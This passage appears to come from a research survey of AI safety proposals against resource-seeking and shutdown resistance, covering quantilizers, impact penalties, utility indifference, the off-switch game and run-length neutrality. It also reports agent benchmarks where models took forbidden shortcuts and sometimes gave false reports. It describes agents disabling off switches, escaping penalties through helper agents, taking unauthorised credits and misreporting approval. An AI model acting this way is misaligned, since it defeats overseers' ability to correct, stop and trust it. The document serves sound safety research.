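Hibbard had already dealt with part of this problem in 2004, in a revised design with two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to behave, and is rewarded for human happiness as judged by the first. The recogniser therefore keeps improving as the machine does, and people can correct it. Yudkowsky's example is a fair criticism of the 2001 design, but less so of the 2004 one.

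The revised design still has a loophole, because the processes that need people's agreement also decide who counts as a person. If 60 out of 100 people agree with the machine's judgements and it stops recognising 20 of those who disagree as people, its approval rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. The machine could also gain agreement by persuading or drugging people, as Hutter feared a reward-seeking agent might do to its teachers.

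Yudkowsky raised a second objection in a later reply, from 2011. He argued that even if the recogniser rejected every picture and doll, the AI would still have a reason to turn all available matter into as many smiling human faces as possible. The resource problem remains because a more accurate recogniser changes what the machine makes, but not how much matter it has a use for.

### Whether such a machine would be incoherent

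Loosemore develops Hibbard's reply into an argument that all such stories are logically incoherent, including one in which an AI told to make people happy puts them on a dopamine drip. He says an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its concepts are vague and that its knowledge may be out of date. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would have every reason to take them seriously. In his view, the stories work only if the AI answers "I don't care". He thinks a machine with this contradiction in its design would most likely notice it and modify itself to be safe.

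Loosemore attributes the stories to one kind of design, in which an AI draws conclusions from explicit statements and maximises expected utility. He contrasts it with systems in which large numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once. In such a system, no single badly worded goal could override everything else. He cites the roughly seven billion humans as working examples of the second kind and says there are no generally intelligent examples of the first.

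His argument about fallibility depends on what the machine might be wrong *about*. A machine that maximises smiles should listen if its programmers say that its plan won't produce smiles. If they say only that they never wanted this kind of smile, that is true but has no bearing on its goal, so it can consistently agree with them and carry on. But if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers intended, their protest is strong evidence that the plan will fail.

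Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the AI's goals against the programmers' intentions, and called it an extremely good idea. But he warned that if the code made the AI maximise the programmers' satisfaction, the AI might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers would rewire them before asking. His objection is reasonable for an AI with a firm rule to ask first and accept the answer. But an AI that maximises satisfaction has no such rule, and asking is only one way it could get a high score. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write or train a firm rule to ask first without ending up with an AI that maximises satisfaction.

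The timing of the machine's understanding also matters. A commenter in a discussion of *Varieties of Doom* distinguishes an AI early in training from the superintelligence it may become. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant. The open question was whether an AI would understand this early enough for them to use it. If it does, they may be able to build its goal from that understanding, which is close to what Hibbard wanted. Present language models understand ordinary requests well without being superintelligent. This supports Hibbard and Loosemore on this point, but it doesn't settle whether training makes a system care about what it understands.

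### The record of earlier warnings

Some researchers had foreseen these problems. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that before starting one, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design still better ones, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

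Muehlhauser and Helm begin *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by citing Good for the idea of runaway self-improvement. The earliest work they cite there on the danger of a machine whose goals differ from ours is by the computer scientist Bill Joy, from 2000, although Wiener had described the basic problem forty years earlier.

Neither Wiener nor Good, however, argued that a harmless goal would give a machine a reason to take everyone's resources. Different people recognised different parts of the problem, at different times:

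| Date | What the writer recognised | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | A machine may pursue a purpose that people did not really want | Wiener |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is useful only if people can control it | Good |
| 1998 | Superintelligences that need atoms and don't value people would kill them | Yudkowsky |
| 1999 | A machine may find no goal that has value for everyone | Fabulich |
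| By 2001 | A machine with a harmless task might consume the solar system | Minsky, in a version told by Yudkowsky |
| 2002 | More intelligence does not by itself produce the right goals | Yudkowsky, by his own account |
| 2003 | A superintelligence with a bad goal would resist changes to it | Bostrom |
| 2007 | Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources | Omohundro |

The date of Minsky's example is uncertain, but *Creating Friendly AI* treats it as something a sceptic might bring up, so the idea was probably familiar by 2001. Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine later, and the 2006 version of his paper listed the use of the environment's physical resources among the machine's advantages.

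Wiener had raised the question of purpose in a leading journal, so it is too strong to say that the field failed to foresee that problem. The claim is closer to the truth for resource acquisition. Before Omohundro, that danger appeared mostly in single examples and passing remarks, which did not show that a machine might seek resources under almost any goal.

Yudkowsky, at least, had read some of the warnings. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he quotes Vinge's prediction that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended", and uses it to support his view that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

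## Changing the goal system so that it wants less

Yudkowsky and Hibbard hoped to give a machine the right goal, or a way to find it. Later researchers assumed that designers would get the goal at least slightly wrong, and looked for goal systems that would limit the damage. Some of their proposals make the agent search less hard for the best plan. Others penalise it for gaining power, or try to remove its reason to resist being switched off.

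### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. It should need fewer resources than a maximiser because it can stop there. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 that was told to make 32 paperclips would not need to check them again once it was 99% sure it had made 32.

A threshold doesn't determine which of the acceptable plans the agent will choose. In the growth model, an agent with ten periods decides how many to spend building machines before it makes any clips. Ten of its eleven plans produce at least 500 clips, and nine of those ten involve building more machines. The maximiser's plan, with seven periods of growth, is one of the nine. A satisficer that picked at random among the acceptable plans would build machines nine times out of ten. If it considered the simplest plans first, it would probably build none,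 but then its safety would depend on the order of its search and not on the threshold.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do its work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, calls this an obvious objection in *New paper* (2015), because maximising is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold. The page introduces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, meant to avoid the problem.

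### Quantilizers

Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution that its designers trust. The distribution gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same job would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1 imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes more like a maximiser.

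The actions in the top tenth have a total base probability of 0.1. The agent scales their probabilities up so that they add up to 1, which multiplies each by ten, and never takes any of the others. If γ(a) is the base probability of action *a*, and P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Suppose one person in a million would respond to a request for paperclips by seizing a steelworks. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 would seize the steelworks with a probability of at most 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000, however many clips it would produce. A maximiser that found the same plan would carry it out if no other plan produced more clips.

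The same reasoning limits expected harm. If the average harm from the base distribution is 3 units, the average harm from this quantilizer is at most 30. As long as the harm is never negative, the designers don't need to know what it is or mention it in the utility function. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

The drawback is that the agent usually misses the best plan. Suppose the plans in the base distribution have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 100.

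| *q* | Average utility | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a *q* of 0.1, the quantilizer gives up only 5% of the utility that a maximiser would get. The loss is much larger if one available plan is worth 10,000 and has a base probability of one in a million. A maximiser would get 10,000, while the quantilizer's average would rise only from 95 to about 95.1. Because the limit that protects people from strange disasters applies to all unlikely plans, it also prevents the agent from reliably finding a strange cure for cancer.

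The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If 1% of people in a job would steal from their employer, and stealing is among the most profitable actions, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 may steal 10% of the time. MIRI reports that Taylor found another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If half of them do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm, the base distribution does no harm on balance, but a quantilizer with a slightly wrong utility function might choose only harmful actions.

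Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose that a disaster needs six steps, and the base distribution gives each a probability of one in ten, so the probability of all six is one in a million. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, with a *q* of 0.1, and each step toward the disaster has the highest expected utility, it will take every step with certainty. Quantilizing once over whole plans would limit the probability of disaster to one in 100,000. But the agent would need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans, and it would have to choose a plan before it knew how the early steps would turn out.

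A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser to do its work, provided that doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. It might not be unusual under a distribution based on the work of AI engineers.

Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision rules covered by their theorems on power-seeking. Taylor's limit still applies, because it holds for every utility function. If actions drawn from the base distribution almost never seize power, a quantilizer will rarely seize power in a single decision. The theorems are more worrying for a designer who has no trusted distribution and gives every available action the same probability.

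Google DeepMind's safety researchers doubt that making an agent optimise less strongly is worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that it would significantly reduce the agent's performance, because it weakens planning everywhere and not just where planning is dangerous. The researchers are more hopeful about a method in which an overseer approves or disapproves of each step, and training never rewards a step for results beyond a short horizon. The report cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps, including in a task where the agent wrote both a program and its tests.

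A short horizon should also reduce resource-seeking, for the same reason that the paperclip maker with only three periods left doesn't build machines. However, the agent will still accumulate resources if the overseer approves of each step without seeing where the steps lead.

### Penalties for gaining power

A designer could instead let the agent look for the best plan, but penalise it for changing the world. The difficulty is deciding which changes to count. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed counting changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP).

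The designers give the agent a main reward function R and several auxiliary ones, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

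R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the last sum makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve.

Suppose a robot's auxiliary goals are making chairs and growing wheat. If it does nothing, it could later score 10 on chairs and 20 on wheat. If it takes over a neighbour's barn, it could score 16 and 29. The changes add up to 6 + 9 = 15, and dividing by the 30 it could score by doing nothing gives a penalty of 0.5. If the barn would add 0.3 to its main reward and λ is 1, taking the barn is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the robot leaves it alone. If λ is 0.5, taking the barn is worth 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the robot takes it.

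Resources such as a barn, a bank account or a faster computer are tempting because they help with many goals. For the same reason, acquiring one changes many of the Q values at once, so AUP penalises it even if nobody listed it among the things to leave alone. AUP penalises losses as well as gains, so it also penalises the robot for burning the barn down if that would prevent it from growing wheat.

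Turner and his co-authors tested the idea in five small grid worlds. While pursuing its goal, an ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner in one world, bumped into a person in another, and disabled its off switch in a third. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead avoided the harmful side effect in all five worlds. The auxiliary goals were random, and a version that learned without planning ahead needed only five of them to avoid most side effects. This suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is closely linked to the ability to achieve others.

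The version without planning did disable its off switch, because it compared each action with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. Under this goal, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the real choice is between 250 points and almost none. Looking enough steps ahead fixes this.

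Other ways of measuring the penalty led to different failures. When the agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase would have kept adding to the penalty. Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. When they penalised only losses of ability, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty, and did, because staying on made it more able. When the penalty's weight, λ, was too high (above 1), the agent never completed a task that would end the run, because ending the run would leave it unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals.

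Stuart Armstrong describes a more serious gap in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, so the agent can avoid it by building a second agent to act in its place. In Armstrong's example, a robot builds a helper and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever serves the robot's main goal. Building the helper incurs no penalty, because the robot could still pursue its auxiliary goal just as well as before if it started at once. From then on the robot does nothing, which is the same action the penalty compares against, so its penalty stays at zero while the helper pursues the main goal without restriction.

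Calculating the penalty over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. The robot can program the helper to preserve the robot's abilities while the robot behaves as the calculation assumes, and to act freely once the robot behaves differently. Some versions of the penalty do limit the helper, particularly those that compare the world with one in which the robot never acted. Even so, Armstrong concludes that an agent can often escape such penalties by restricting its own future actions. He compares the agent to a person who wants to keep a steady ability to get cash, and carries very little but always has a bank card.

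Turner later suggested removing the auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. Building a helper that made the agent much more likely to succeed would then seem to incur a penalty. But Armstrong pointed out that the agent could time the helper's construction so that pausing for a turn would be no worse than continuing. It would then incur no penalty while building the helper or while standing idle afterwards. Turner thought this was probably a fixable fault in how the formula measures inaction, though he acknowledged that none of his other improvements had fixed it.

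More recent work has focused on the weight λ, which designers otherwise have to guess. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it as the system runs, using a statistical method that keeps the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes below a chosen level. It also replaces the Q values with other scores, which makes the method easier to apply to large systems. This is an improvement for frequent, small mistakes that people can recognise. It is less useful against a takeover, because a single takeover could be permanent even if the system kept to a limit of one bad outcome in a thousand.

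### Making the agent indifferent to its off switch

AUP penalises resistance to shutdown along with many other things, but another approach deals with shutdown directly. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A very intelligent AI could get around this by first taking control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens, so that it would have no reason to prevent it.

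Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues developed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found that it fails. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A corrigible system at least tolerates shutdown, doesn't manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds other systems.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The obvious design uses U_N if they don't press the button and U_S if they do.

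Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 100 to normal work and 40 to shutting down, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press its shutdown button. Its expected utility is 70. If disabling the button uses up 10 units of utility, the agent can expect 90 by doing so, so it disables the button. If shutting down were worth 150 instead, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

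Utility indifference adds a correction to the value of shutdown:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action. The correction compensates the agent for whatever it loses when somebody presses the button. In the example the correction is 60, which makes shutdown worth 100, the same as normal work. Disabling the button would now reduce the agent's expected utility from 100 to 90, so the agent leaves the button alone. If somebody presses it, the agent shuts down, because that is still its best action under U_S.

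But an agent that loses nothing from shutdown has no incentive to make sure it can shut down properly. Soares and his co-authors give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work, which lowers the agent's utility by 1. If they don't obey it, they will keep digging after the agent has stopped, which lowers U_S by a million.

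| Software | Normal work | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 40 | 59 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the safety feature because the correction offsets its entire loss from the disaster. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how little the agent saves or how much harm results. The agent will shut down if someone presses the button, but it won't use any resources to keep the button working or to make the systems it builds respond to the button.

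The LessWrong page *utility indifference* attributes the fault in a similar formula to its minus sign and gives a general rule, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The correction subtracts the value of shutdown, so the agent receives a larger correction if it makes shutdown worse.

Soares and his co-authors found a second, stranger fault. With the correction, the agent values each action by how well things would go *if nobody pressed the button*. If it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, even though heads is no more likely than before. A more powerful agent might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever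 it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and his co-authors thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this second fault, but they were less hopeful about the first. Ordering the agent to preserve the shutdown button no matter what would not solve the problem either, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, as in the 32-paperclip problem.

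*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a later design that adds further terms to the agent's reward. The design worked in simulations of several toy universes, and the paper proves that it works in a broad range of others under certain conditions. One condition is that the agent can keep its reward function exactly as it is. Such a proof is useful mainly as a list of conditions for designers to check, but nobody can yet check them for the real world.

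*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's final goal. People keep the off button out of the agent's reach, and if the agent becomes clever enough to escape their control, it will press the button and stop. Soares and his co-authors had objected that such an agent might threaten or manipulate people into switching it off. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, but the proposal depends on the agent finding it easier to press the button itself than to frighten someone else into pressing it.

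### Uncertainty about what people want

Utility indifference treats the person at the off switch as a source of random interruptions, but Stuart Russell and his colleagues thought the agent should treat the person as a source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

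Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 40 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −60. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case is true and chooses correctly, the outcome is worth 40 in the good case and 0 in the bad one. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the robot does not disable its off switch.

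Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The robot waits because the decision gives it information about the plan, not because it values obedience.

People make mistakes, so the table shows the expected value of each choice if the human decides wrongly some of the time, first for the robot above and then for one that is 95% sure its plan is good.

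| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | Wait, human wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 28 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| 95% | 35 | 38 | 33.9 | 21.6 |

The less confident robot waits unless the human is wrong more than 39% of the time. For the more confident robot, the threshold is about 7%. People sometimes want a robot that doesn't wait. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that wrongly judges adults to be as unreliable as toddlers would make the same calculation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of human error, in which deferring depends on how reliable the agent considers its own judgement and the human's.

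The robot also has to consider the right possibilities, and Soares and his co-authors warned in 2015 that it might not. Suppose an agent is unsure what satisfies people, but certain that it should maximise their inner satisfaction. It will study which drugs work best, and it will still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them, because its uncertainty does not extend to whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

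Turner and colleagues cite Ryan Carey's 2018 paper on this worry as a demonstration that the framework behind the off-switch game needs a correct model of the form that human preferences can take. A change to the example shows how a wrong model can remove the robot's incentive to wait. Suppose that the plan would poison a river, which makes it worth −60, but the designers never included rivers among the things a person might care about. The robot therefore believes that the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 40 and a 30% chance of being worth 5. Acting at once seems to be worth 29.5, while waiting seems to be worth only 29.2 if the robot thinks the human has even a 1% chance of stopping a good plan by mistake.

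The robot now bypasses the switch. It is still uncertain, but none of the possibilities it considers would give the human a reason to use the switch. If the human reaches for it anyway, the robot can only conclude that the human has made a mistake.

In the original off-switch game, the human always knows what the AI's plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. If the AI sees everything the human sees, it has no incentive to defer, even though both want the same thing. In this version of the game, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI *less* willing to defer.

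This limits the assurance that the off-switch game can provide about very capable machines. The robot has an incentive to wait because the human knows things it doesn't, and that incentive shrinks as the robot learns. This may do no harm if the robot has learned human wishes correctly, but if it has become very sure of a slightly wrong version of them, it will have no incentive to wait when people need to correct it.

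Several newer designs therefore make deference a separate requirement instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five ranked utility functions. Deferring to people comes first, followed by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact (a version of AUP) and finally doing the task. The weights are so unequal that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the partially observable game and extends the guarantees to multi-step games.

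*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task the robot is helping with. In "non-Archimedean" utilities, some considerations outweigh any amount of others, as deference outweighs the task in Nayebi's design.

Ranking the requirements addresses the worst fault of utility indifference, because it gives the agent a strong reason to keep the switch working. It could also bring back the problem of an agent that will do anything to preserve its switch. If access to the switch ranks above having little impact, a small increase in the probability that the switch works could justify a very large impact. Whether that happens depends on how the designers define access. Proofs about a utility function also don't show that training will produce a system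 that has it.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley begins with a theorem about why the shutdown problem is hard. It concerns an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press the button itself. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed.

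Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cared about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running but stop when asked, partly because the request would be evidence that something was about to go wrong. This is a fair description of a system that already cares enough about what people want, but Thornley's proposal is meant for designers who can't be sure they have built one.

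He suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in a five-step run, but has no preference between any five-step run and any two-step run. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because adding one coin to the longer run doesn't make the agent prefer it, just as an extra £1 didn't settle the choice between the painting and the piano.

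Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the proposal in 2026 by training agents with deep reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Their reward for collecting coins fell when they kept choosing runs of the same length, so they learned to vary the length at random. The researchers measured two things:

- *Neutrality* is −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
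- *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The agents came close to the maximum on both measures. This is encouraging because it shows that ordinary training methods can produce the pattern Thornley wanted. But the agents operated on small grids, where they had nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, and their random choice of run lengths is only indirect evidence that a more capable system would not resist shutdown.

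Thorstad's main criticism is that neutrality about run length makes an agent give up too much. Suppose that a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 99. An ordinary maximiser delays shutdown and collects 99. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50 on average, but it still gets the maximum score for Usefulness, because it does as well as possible in whichever run it chooses. If the long run offered a million coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Thorstad compares this to someone who decides not to pay tax because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid. That person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run.

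Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from the ordinary sense of the word. How much this matters depends on the job. A warehouse robot that is equally willing to stop at noon or at six would be a nuisance if it chose when to stop, but less of one if its owner normally decided. For a system that might otherwise resist being switched off, some loss of ordinary usefulness could be worth accepting.

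Thornley's proposal also leaves most of the reasons for gathering resources in place. In a ten-period run, a paperclip maker with no preference about how long it runs still does best by spending seven periods building machines, and it can still use other people's metal. However, it has no reason to stop those people from switching it off.

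## What trained AI systems do when resources and tools are within reach

Most of the goal systems described so far exist only in theory or in small grid worlds. Companies now give language models access to computers, budgets and passwords, so researchers can observe what trained systems do when they have the chance to take resources.

### What would count as evidence

A model that rents a larger server because its user asked for one is only following instructions. Its behaviour would be better evidence for instrumental convergence if three things were true:

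- Nobody told it to get the resource, or somebody told it not to.
- It took more than its task required.
- It did the same in tasks with different goals.

Researchers need to compare how often a model takes computing credits when they are useful to it and when they are not. If the rates are the same, usefulness can't be the reason it takes them.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives three further reasons for caution. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A test that asks a model to play a character may measure only how it plays that character. A model may also break a rule because it misunderstood its instructions. One well-known study reported that models often sabotaged their own shutdown while working through simple maths problems, but a later analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda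 traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

In an earlier test, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues examined whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count it among the more direct tests of the thesis, but they rate it as only moderately realistic and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. Their own benchmark concerns what models tend to do.

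### Shortcuts in seven office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven jobs that a remote assistant might do at a computer terminal. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to stop a cloud service from running short of budget, and it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to submit a job to a cluster of processors before a deadline, and it could use a higher-limit account that nobody assigned to it. Other shortcuts keep something running, for example by disabling the controls that are about to end a training run.

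The agent learns about the shortcut from policy documents, logs and tools, much as an employee would. The instructions never mention it. A program then checks the computer's state to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the result doesn't depend on the reasons the agent gave.

Each job came in eight versions, and each model tried each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows how many of those 86 runs came from each version, out of 210 runs per version.

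| Version | Shortcuts taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, but with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, success critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, success critical and described in existential terms | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
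| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two versions that permit the shortcut are the most informative about instrumental reasons. The models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, so they were responding to its usefulness rather than taking whatever was available. These 18 cases are not misbehaviour, because the models had permission.

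Blocking the official route had the largest effect, while raising the stakes had none. This is what we would expect from Carlsmith's comparison between taking power and the best alternative. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to an agent and breaking the rule subtracts 3. With the official route open, the agent can get 10 by following the rules or 7 by taking the shortcut. If finishing is worth 100 instead, the official route is still better, at 100 against 97. If the official route is blocked, the agent can get only 7 or nothing, so it takes the shortcut. Higher stakes should matter only when the official route is blocked, and the benchmark has no version that combines higher stakes with a blocked route.

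The results provide much weaker evidence on whether models take more than they need. When the official route was blocked, models could finish only by taking the shortcut. In one such run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after making all the savings the rules allowed, and it took exactly 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. An unconstrained agent maximising the probability that the service stayed up would have taken the 500 credits and then looked for more, in case it had miscounted.

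Most models also left the shortcut unused most of the time, even when it was the only way to succeed. They did not use it in 173 of the 210 runs with a blocked route. Some may not have seen how to use it, but GPT-5.5's report suggests that others stopped because the rules required it.

The models differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks produced 73 of the cases: the budget task, one about overriding a maintenance pause, and one about keeping a virtual machine usable past its closing date. The other 13 came from four tasks, including the one with the unassigned account, which is the closest to seizing computing power.

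This unevenness counts against a sweeping version of Goal Pursuit, Thorstad's name for the claim that many agents would in fact pursue certain means. The credits were equally useful to all ten models, so the models should have behaved more alike if usefulness alone determined what they did. What they had learned about obeying rules evidently also affected their behaviour.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used a model to help review the 86 cases, and found that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limit, before acting. So ignorance of the rule explains few of the cases, although an agent can open a document without taking it in. Some final reports were also false. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer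 as "finance-approved". The researchers do not treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users.

Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. In a repeat of the blocked version on the three worst tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt itself, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. The approved way to report is easy to add, and it works by giving the agent a better alternative rather than by making the shortcut less tempting.

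Few agents seemed to suspect a test, though an agent might suspect one without saying so. Reviewers found clear statements of suspicion in 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the agent did not take the shortcut.

### Ten jobs for a system administrator

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tests whether a model takes more than its task needs. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned tasks require. The model works as the administrator of a Linux computer and should use no more access than each job requires. For example, if the job is to create an account that can only read log files, a model that also gives itself full control of the machine has exceeded the task.

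Each run consisted of ten jobs in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. The model could see the names of the remaining jobs and received test results as it worked. The four conditions were a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed less than 70% of the tests, a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. Seven models each did ten runs per condition, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

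Five judges, each a prompt to a language model, read the record of commands and stated reasons, looking for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. A combined judge then gave an overall verdict, so that one act would not count several times. The judges tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues rewrote the prompts several times to make them less strict. The final version flagged 51 jobs as power-seeking, but human reviewers still overturned 11 of those flags. The remaining 40 jobs are 1.4% of the total.

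The table gives the resource judge's average score for each model, which nobody corrected, next to the corrected overall rate.

| Model | Resource acquisition, uncorrected | Power-seeking overall, corrected |
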